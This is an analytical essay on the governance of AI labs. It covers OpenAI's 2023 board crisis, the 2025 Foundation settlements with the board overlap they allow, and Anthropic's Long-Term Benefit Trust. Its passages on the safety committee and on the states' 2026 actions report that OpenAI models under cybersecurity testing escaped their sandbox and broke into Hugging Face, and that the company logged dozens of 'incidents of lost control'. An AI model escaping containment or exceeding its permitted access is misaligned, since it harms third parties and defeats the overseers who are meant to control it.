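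Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the organisation of betraying its nonprofit mission. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Witnesses described the firing under oath, but they did so two and a half years later and had interests of their own.

### Four votes out of six

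The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president and the board's chairman) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked for the company. The three members from outside the company were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Confino (2023) pointed out during the crisis that even Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, could not tell the board what to do.

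Under the 2016 bylaws that OpenAI filed with California, a majority of the directors, acting as members, could remove a director without notice or a meeting. Acting as the board, they needed either 48 hours' notice for a special meeting or every director's consent to act without one. If these rules still applied in 2023, four directors could not secretly dismiss Altman as chief executive while he and Brockman were on the board. But the four could first remove both men from the board by signing a consent as members. As the only remaining directors, they could then dismiss Altman by unanimous consent.

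On November 16, the day before the announcement, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed the document ending Altman's employment, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman also lost his board seat and quit his job in protest.

The four directors who removed Altman were the smallest possible majority, and they had only recently become one. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever testifies that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with him. That happened when several directors left in quick succession for different reasons. Control of a self-perpetuating board can therefore shift by accident if members leave and the others don't fill their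 seats.

Altman's allies could have used the same power against his critics. In October 2023 Toner published an article that praised OpenAI's competitor Anthropic and criticised OpenAI. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me* reports Brockman's testimony that he had also wanted her off the board, and had wanted D'Angelo removed or partly recused because Quora had launched a competing chatbot. Removing a director took four votes, so the three insiders and the three independent directors each needed a vote from the other group. The independents got theirs when Sutskever changed sides.

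### The case against Altman

At the request of the three independent directors, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever sent it to them as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

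Toner testified that Altman's firing had no single cause, and described a pattern concerning his "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure could work only if management kept the board informed, and that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them (Piedmont Exedra).

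The public heard almost none of this at the time. PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* reported that the board announced Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, then refused to give specific reasons.

### Staff, Microsoft and a share sale

After the firing, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it could be consistent with the mission, according to Sutskever, who disagreed. That weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever, who opposed the merger, recalled that the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

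On Sunday the board stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, according to Good Morning America. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also offered to hire everyone else at OpenAI.

More than 750 of OpenAI's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join Altman at Microsoft. According to Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024), they also demanded the board's resignation. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, signed first. Sutskever also signed, and later said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

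The executives used the letter partly as a bargaining tool. In text messages shown at the trial, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send it. She replied that it wouldn't matter because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". Early on Monday she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were close to getting the board to resign, and that Sutskever had signed "our petition". The texts don't show how many employees signed out of conviction and how many because their managers and colleagues had.

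Money may also have mattered. OpenAI was preparing to let employees sell some of their shares, and Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* mentions a rumoured valuation of $80 billion. The sale gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back, but also a reason not to carry out their threat to quit, since their shares would be worth little if the staff left. Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about his own shares. After Altman returned, the company gave employees an extra month to sign up for the sale.

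None of this took away the directors' votes. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and after Sutskever changed his mind the other three were still a majority. Those three could have kept Shear and elected allies to the empty seats. But if the staff had left for Microsoft, they would have controlled a company with about twenty employees, while its former researchers built the same kind of models outside the board's control.

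### Who elected the new board

On November 21, OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" for Altman to return with a new initial board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo (404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*). OpenAI formally announced the change on November 29.

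The serving directors still had to elect the newcomers, so Taylor and Summers could have taken office in either of two ways:

- the four directors elected them, and then McCauley, Sutskever and Toner resigned;
- those three resigned first, and D'Angelo, as the only director left, elected the newcomers himself.

OpenAI announced the new directors without explaining who voted for them. Whoever voted, the new board got its legal authority from the old one. OpenAI dates its decision to rehire Altman to November 21, so the directors who had fired him were probably still the lawful board at the time.

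People without a vote on a board can still influence the choice of candidates. During the weekend, D'Angelo tried to get the board to agree on what Altman called a "configuration". Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it didn't work. Altman, whom the board had just dismissed as chief executive, and Nadella, whose company was an investor without a vote, could apparently reject at least one proposal.

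Musk's complaint alleges that Altman handpicked "compliant allies" for the new board and that Microsoft approved them (HackerNoon's *Microsoft's Shadow Looms Over OpenAI* (2024)). The suit failed, and the terms of Altman's return were less one-sided than the complaint suggests. D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, stayed on the board. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at that point, and the new board promised an independent review. Sutskever, who had lost his own seat, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

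Microsoft had learned about the firing too late to influence it. It then gained a non-voting observer seat, which let it follow the board's discussions. It gave up the seat in July 2024, after antitrust regulators began to look into the arrangement.

Altman and Taylor wrote in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that the new board's tasks were to find more directors, strengthen governance and oversee the review. On March 8, 2024, OpenAI announced three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of Instacart. Altman rejoined the board the same day.

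| Date | Directors | Votes needed to elect or remove a director by written consent, under the 2016 bylaws |
|---|---|---|
| November 16, 2023 | Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner | 4 of 6 |
| After the firing | D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner | 3 of 4 |
| After the agreement took effect | D'Angelo, Summers, Taylor | 2 of 3 |
| March 2024 | Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Simo, Summers, Taylor | 4 of 7 |

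Taylor and Summers, the two directors who had joined through the November agreement, together had enough votes to choose all the others. Whoever chooses the two or three members of a small interim board largely determines who picks the permanent directors.

The new directors also had different expertise. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that she worried they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the directors they replaced. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, but OpenAI's published biographies of the new directors support her on this point, because they emphasise experience in running and advising large organisations.

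OpenAI's initial board had no end date, unlike Pacifica's interim board. Taylor wrote in November 2023 that he intended to step away once the transitional tasks were complete. He was still chair during the trial in May 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He may have had good reasons to stay, but nobody outside the board could have held him to his plan.

### The outside review

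In December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down. The firm did not attribute the decision to concerns about safety, the speed of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. It concluded that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons and that the board had acted within its broad discretion. But it also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had rushed the decision without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

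The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate" removal doesn't show that the directors were wrong to dismiss him, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for reasons that don't oblige it to. David Schizer, a scholar of nonprofit law and a paid expert for Musk, testified that a board may properly discharge a chief executive who isn't advancing the mission. He also thought that no board should tolerate a chief executive who released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that none was necessary, but he was assuming that Musk's lawyers could prove this allegation.

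Critics objected to how little OpenAI disclosed. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that the published account did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. *An OA update*, a forum post from shortly before the results came out, predicted that the review would exonerate Altman because its scope had probably been too narrow from the start. The prediction was correct, but the post offered little evidence about the scope. A more basic problem is that the committee's two members owed their seats to the agreement that had brought Altman back. Finding that he should have stayed fired would have reopened the crisis they had joined the board to end.

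Toner and McCauley complained when the review ended. They had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024).

The finding that safety was not the cause is probably right in a narrow sense. None of the directors' public testimony describes a dangerous model they were trying to stop, and Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related". But one of the memo's accusations was that Altman had misled Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed to go before OpenAI's internal safety board, though Sutskever later admitted he knew this only second-hand. A board with a safety mandate usually depends on the chief executive to tell it what the models can do and who has tested them, so doubts about the chief executive's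 honesty are hard to separate from doubts about safety.

### Bad preparation or a hopeless position

One explanation for the board's defeat is that it handled the firing badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He had not checked any of Murati's second-hand stories with the people involved, and he knew of no other director who had. Altman testified that he told the board at the time that this was a "terrible way to execute" the decision (Lopatto, 2026).

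The directors also left the public defence of their decision to Murati without making sure she would take it on. According to Toner, Murati didn't want to be interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the firing, and did not realize that her own support would have done the most to legitimize it. On this view, the board might have won if it had collected firsthand evidence, recruited a committed successor and explained itself to staff on the first day.

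But careful preparation would have meant telling more people, and the directors feared that Altman would find out. Their fear was reasonable, because insiders had discussed removing Toner a few weeks earlier and the majority needed all four votes.

Better information might not have been enough either. Murati, who supplied the evidence against Altman, and Sutskever, who wrote it up, knew the case better than any other executive, but both signed the letter. Neither seems to have concluded that Altman was innocent, but both thought losing the staff would be worse than keeping him. Altman also kept his job after evidence came out at the trial in 2026, though by then the company and much of its leadership had changed.

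The other explanation is that no self-perpetuating board can hold out once staff and funders are ready to leave together. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School partly support this. According to Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, they argue that the staff's threat to leave forced the board to reverse course, and that the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Altman stayed, the directors most concerned about safety left, and several leading researchers later left too.

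Fried thinks the directors had too much freedom to damage the company, not that they were too weak, and that someone should be able to remove guardians who go too far. The same facts also suggest a different remedy, making it harder for staff and investors to leave. His claim that the episode left safety worse off is hard to test, because nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved under another chief executive, or how Microsoft would have managed the researchers.

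The two explanations are compatible. The vague announcement probably made more people want to leave, and Microsoft's offer made leaving easy. The offer seems more important, because angry employees with nowhere to go have much less power over a board. Altman wrote afterwards that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, so there is no way to tell whether the 750 people who threatened to leave would have gone, or whether the directors could have kept enough of them by waiting another week.

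OpenAI's employees could leave unusually easily. The company's main assets were its researchers and its computing power, much of it supplied by Microsoft, and it was small enough for one employer to offer everyone a job over a weekend. Bosch's engineers couldn't take their factories to a competitor, and even at an AI company, many thousands of employees would be harder to hire away so quickly. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring gave its nonprofit board clearer legal powers over the business, but those powers don't stop employees from leaving.

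Fried and Reiter count only three companies, including OpenAI, that have ever had mission guardians able to override investors. The OpenAI case therefore shows that a board with full legal control can lose within a week, but not how often this would happen. Sutskever and Murati have since founded their own AI companies, and neither gave theirs a guardian body.

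## OpenAI's Foundation board since the 2025 settlements

In December 2024, a year after the 2023 crisis, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business and make the nonprofit a separate charity for causes such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could object. In May 2025 OpenAI changed the plan so that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control of the business, which would become a public benefit corporation. In October both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for about twenty commitments.

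California's list is in the memorandum of understanding that OpenAI signed on October 27, 2025. Delaware's is in a Statement of No Objection issued the next day. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gives its terms. Jennings's office had hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine the deal. It was acting for the nonprofit's beneficiaries, which it identified as "all of humanity".

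### What the Class N shares control

The Foundation's Class N shares, which are separate from its ordinary shares, let its board appoint and remove the company's directors for as long as it holds them. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its governance guidelines;
- sell itself or its material assets;
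- issue more Class N shares, or create other shares that vote on directors (with exceptions for an existing class, Class B);
- change its charter or bylaws, by merger or otherwise, in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder.

These approvals block the usual ways of getting around a controlling shareholder, such as issuing new voting shares to dilute its votes. The Foundation can therefore lose its right to appoint directors only if it agrees. Its board could give up the shares, accept a change to the company's charter, or approve a sale of the company. Nine of the eleven people voting on any of these would also be directors of the company.

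The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that removes its right to appoint directors. The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the shares. The notice clause doesn't mention this, but giving up the shares would almost certainly count as a change of control.

According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the company's charter lets stockholders, as well as the Foundation, remove directors. Stockholders need a two-thirds vote and can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, which is three directors on a nine-person board. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors could remove directors they disliked but not install their own.

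### What happens if the Foundation sells its stake

The Foundation's right to appoint directors doesn't depend on its roughly 26% stake. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still control the company's board. Both belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI, and they want stock market regulators to make sure investors know about this arrangement before the company goes public.

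A sale would still weaken the Foundation, because its ordinary shares help protect the directors it appoints. Suppose that removing a director takes two-thirds of all votes and that every ordinary share has one vote. If the Foundation votes its 26% against removal, about 90% of the other shares must vote for removal. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If that money all went into new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22%, and removal would need about 86% of the other shares. If the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, removal would need only 67%.

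The Foundation has an ordinary reason to sell some shares, since it needs cash to make grants. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year.

Class N shares can protect the people on the board as well as the mission. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit in February 2025, just after Elon Musk made an unsolicited takeover bid. Not For Private Gain's statement argues that if most Foundation directors are loyal mainly to the company, the shares' main effect is to strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The shares were supposed to make the board independent, but in that case they would entrench it.

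### The safety committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board but has authority over the company. It can require the company to reduce a risk, including by stopping the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. This power is useful if the thresholds are out of date. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not updated the document containing them since April 2025.

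On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives whatever its directors receive. The memorandum doesn't bar the committee's other members from that board.

The committee has used its powers. Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that it had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence than anything in the documents, though he didn't say which models were delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything that would hurt the business much.

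The committee depends on the company for information and staff. OpenAI agreed to provide the Foundation with the people and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable. The board could therefore insist on a full-time safety staff. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

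In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that the tests did not need to stop. After the models crashed an internal server on July 4, the company fixed it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee.

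The memorandum gives the committee oversight of model development as well as release, so it probably had the authority to stop the tests. But a committee of part-time directors can more easily hold up a release, which it normally reviews, than an experiment it may not know about. OpenAI later had the committee oversee its investigation.

### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

OpenAI agreed that, within a year, a second Foundation director would not sit on the company's board. In July 2026, as it prepared for a possible stock market listing, it added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY as directors (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). They joined both the Foundation and company boards. On September 9, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had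 advised the US government, to its own board only.

The business ties in the table come from Not For Private Gain's September 2026 list, which it compiled before Christiano joined.

| Foundation director | Also a company director? | Business ties listed |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | OpenAI's chief executive; has investments in its partners and suppliers |
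| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None named |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None named |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None named |
| Zico Kolter | No | None named |
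| Paul Christiano | No | Not covered |

Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, not serve on the company's board. Whether the appointment meets California's condition is less clear. The memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means serving in October 2025, one of the existing directors should have left the company's board. OpenAI's page on its structure fits that reading, because it described a second Foundation director who would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. But "current" could also mean current at the deadline, and even OpenAI's critics count the appointment as compliant. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, concluded that OpenAI had done the bare minimum.

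The difference between the readings matters because moving an existing director would have reduced the overlap to eight people, whereas adding Christiano left it at nine. If six votes are enough to elect or remove a director, those nine can choose every future Foundation director without either of the other two. If the terms of OpenAI's 2016 bylaws still apply, the nine could also remove Christiano or Kolter without giving a reason, but the agreements would then require them to find a replacement.

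### The argument over the overlap

Critics argue the overlap makes the Foundation's control meaningless. The Foundation needs six votes to remove a company director. Even if Kolter and Christiano both agree, at least four votes must come from people who serve on the company's board with that director. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control is "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the conflict of interest "baked into" the arrangement.

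The safeguards against conflicts also rely on the company. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training in keeping their duties apart, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. *OpenAI Report Card* also cites a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the settlement. Altman and D'Angelo both owned shares in Cerebras.

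OpenAI says the shared membership is meant "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. The 2023 crisis gives this some support, since the old directors complained that management kept them uninformed, and members of the company's board see its papers. But Kolter gets the same papers as an observer without a seat, so directors don't need to serve on both boards to be well informed. The overlap does prevent open conflict between the two boards, which helps the company run smoothly but also removes the disagreements that a guardian body exists to raise.

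OpenAI's Joshua Achiam also defended the company's motives at an OpenAI event after the restructuring. He said that critics "think we’re not sincere, but we are in fact totally sincere", according to the *Writeup of OpenAI Forum event with Jason Kwon and Joshua Achiam*. He may well be right, but sincerity doesn't answer the critics' main point, because even honest directors can come to see the company's interests as the mission.

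The attorneys general defended the settlement as a whole more than the overlap. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritised safety. Jennings stressed that OpenAI had accepted "primacy for safety and security". Their best argument for the overlap is the rule that company directors must consider only the mission on safety issues. Both boards have the same duty on those issues, so a person who sits on both has no conflicting duties on them.

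That argument covers legal duties but not personal or financial interests. A director whose own business depends on OpenAI's models still benefits when OpenAI releases a better one. The Foundation also has a financial interest, which adding more Foundation-only directors would not remove. It holds shares in the company and a warrant that gives it more equity if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement warned that this could bias the safety committee towards speed.

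"Capture by design" is too strong for the evidence so far, since the committee has delayed releases and nobody has shown that it gave way to the company on a safety decision. But the design makes capture easy. It also makes capture hard to detect, because a board that obeyed the company would leave nearly the same public record as one that agreed with it on the merits.

### What the states can see, and which terms expire

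The settlements give the attorneys general more regular contact with OpenAI than charity regulators usually have. California's attorney general can meet with members of the Foundation's mission committee twice a year and with senior company executives every quarter, and they must make themselves available. The office must also receive a copy of the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. It can hire experts to review major transactions at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

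An attorney general who objects to a proposed change after receiving notice can't veto it, and has to negotiate or persuade a judge. The memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It requires the Foundation to notify California before moving its headquarters out of the state, but not before electing directors, even if it replaces half its board. Pennsylvania obtained advance notice of director elections from the Hershey trustees in 2016.

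The memorandum has no expiry date, and ending it takes the written consent of both sides. Individual terms last for different lengths of time:

| Term | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| The Foundation's power to appoint and remove company directors, and its approval rights | As long as it holds the Class N shares |
| A second Foundation-only director | Had to be in place by late October 2026; no minimum term |
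| Kolter as chair of the safety committee | Named only for the start; any later chair must also stay off the company's board |
| The Foundation's existing mission | Guaranteed only at the time of the restructuring |
| Free staff and services for the Foundation | Until the Foundation agrees in writing to end them |

The memorandum may be weakest on the Foundation's mission. It requires OpenAI to notify California before the company's mission changes, but not before the Foundation's does. Charity law would still limit such a change, and Delaware would probably count it as a significant change in governance. A later attorney general could also agree to end the memorandum, much as Pennsylvania's attorney general once loosened the reforms that Hershey's managers had accepted.

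### Musk's lawsuit and who may sue

Musk co-founded and funded OpenAI but left its board long before he sued. His case reached a jury in May 2026, so a founder and donor can sometimes get a dispute over a charity's purpose to trial without a state official bringing it. Musk had tried to involve California's attorney general, Bonta, by naming him in the complaint. Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him, arguing partly that the Eleventh Amendment, which restricts suits against states in federal court, barred the claim (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025).

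Musk's lawsuit does little to help anyone else sue. Few people have his history with OpenAI or could pay for such a trial, and a federal trial court's rulings don't bind other judges. Because the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed the claims, the court never had to decide whether it could change the board. Unless an appeal revives the case, the attorneys general remain the main parties with the right to act for the public over the Foundation's conduct.

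The trial made more evidence public. Most of what outsiders know about how the safety committee works comes from Kolter's testimony, and the disclosures about directors' investments prompted questions from a congressional committee and ten state attorneys general, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

### The states' actions in 2026

Both states that settled with OpenAI in 2025 subpoenaed it over the Hugging Face attack. California served its subpoena on September 30 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Delaware had also served one, a year after approving the restructuring. The subpoenas can force OpenAI to hand over documents, but they are not rulings.

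On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company it is supposed to restrain. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investors but disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

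OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta brought the case under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not under charity law. He seeks orders to stop the alleged practices, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the surrender of any resulting profits. None of these remedies involves a board seat. Consumer law probably suited him better because he needs to prove only what OpenAI did and what it told the public, not what the Foundation's directors knew.

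### Whether any of this could change the board

A judge is unlikely to remove a Foundation director in any of these cases. Under Delaware's removal statute, only the corporation or a member can ask a court to do so. California's statute lets the attorney general ask, but it covers charities formed in California, and the Foundation was formed in Delaware. Bonta would also have to overcome the internal affairs doctrine, under which Delaware law governs the Foundation's internal matters. A letter to him from OpenAI (2025) shows that critics had already urged him to treat the doctrine as inapplicable. Jennings wouldn't have this problem, and she could sue the Foundation's directors for breach of duty as the representative of its beneficiaries.

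Any such suit would depend heavily on what the safety committee knew before July 2026. If its members heard about the earlier escapes and did nothing, an attorney general would have the dates and documents that neglect cases usually lack. If nobody told them, the company's managers are mostly at fault, and the natural remedy is a better reporting rule. The subpoenas could reveal what the committee knew, but the states may not publish what they find.

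A settlement is a more likely way for the board to change. The states have already negotiated two Foundation-only seats, Kolter's and Christiano's, when their only leverage was an objection to a restructuring. With a lawsuit pending that OpenAI would like resolved before its stock market listing, Bonta could ask for several more such seats, or for notice before elections. He would need at least six Foundation-only directors on the current eleven-seat board to take the majority away from people who also run the company. OpenAI would surely resist that harder than it resisted adding Christiano.

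## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust from its founding to the stock market listing

None of the trustees of Anthropic's trust is a director of the company, so it avoids a problem at OpenAI, where nine people sit on both the Foundation's board and the board it is supposed to check. But Anthropic's trustees were slow to fill the board seats they controlled, and when the company listed its shares in November 2026, it gave its founders and employees votes that limit what the trustees can do.

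### What the trustees can do

The five trustees serve one-year terms. They fill seats by majority vote and can renew a colleague's term any number of times, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on the final prospectus. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees had to consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views. Under the final prospectus, they instead give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. The company has no vote on new trustees in either case.

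One-year terms let trustees drop a colleague who has stopped doing the job. They also let five friends re-elect one another for decades.

The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, but in 2023 the company said their task was to ensure that it responsibly balances stockholders' financial interests with its public benefit purpose and the interests of the people it affects. This safety mandate is weaker than that of OpenAI's company directors, who may not consider stockholders' interests at all on safety questions. An Anthropic trustee who thought a risky release was worth the money might be wrong, but would not clearly be in breach of the mandate.

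The trust's four directors can outvote the other three on anything the board decides, including who runs the company. The trustees can also remove those four through the trust's Class T stock, now a single share. If they dislike a decision, they can replace the directors who made it, or threaten to.

Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, as loops found in the charter. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. That presumably refers to the trust's directors, since the right to notice doesn't let the trust block anything. The trustees can also ask the company for information and resources. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic may refuse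 in order to protect confidential customer information, or if the cost would be clearly unreasonable.

### From one director to four

Anthropic wrote an earlier version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its investment documents in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to redesign it and look for trustees. After a year-long search, Anthropic's board chose five:

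- Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair;
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation;
- Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action;
- Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US;
- Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026.

By October 2026, only Shah was still a trustee.

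The trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed and the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic said it delayed this because young companies often work best with few people in charge and because nobody had tried this structure before.

The trustees were slow to fill even the seats they controlled. They could elect a director from 2023, but Jay Kreps, a technology executive, did not join the board until 2024, and critics took such delays as a sign of passivity. In April 2026 the trust's appointees became a majority of the board. They were Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis.

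The majority lasted only until May, when Kreps resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. The trustees had still not replaced him in early October. That left three directors from the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The charter of the time let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so for more than four months Dario Amodei would have won any vote that split the board along those lines, even though the trust was entitled to a majority.

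No such split is known to have happened, and finding a director for a company about to list its shares takes time. Still, the trustees could have restored their majority by electing one person.

The trust was also short of trustees. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. He left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). That left Shah, Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) had announced in July. Until the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, any two of them could probably have chosen a director or a new trustee. The fifth seat was still vacant when Anthropic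 filed its final prospectus, so a two-two split among the four trustees would block any appointment.

Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee who holds no equity can still have something to gain from the company. A trustee who might want a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, much like the ferry trustees who hoped for consulting contracts. The move doesn't show that Cuéllar favoured the company while he was a trustee.

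### Five classes of shares

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, and the sale closed two days later (Anthropic, 2026). The company now has five classes of stock, and the shareholders with most of the economic interest do not hold most of the votes.

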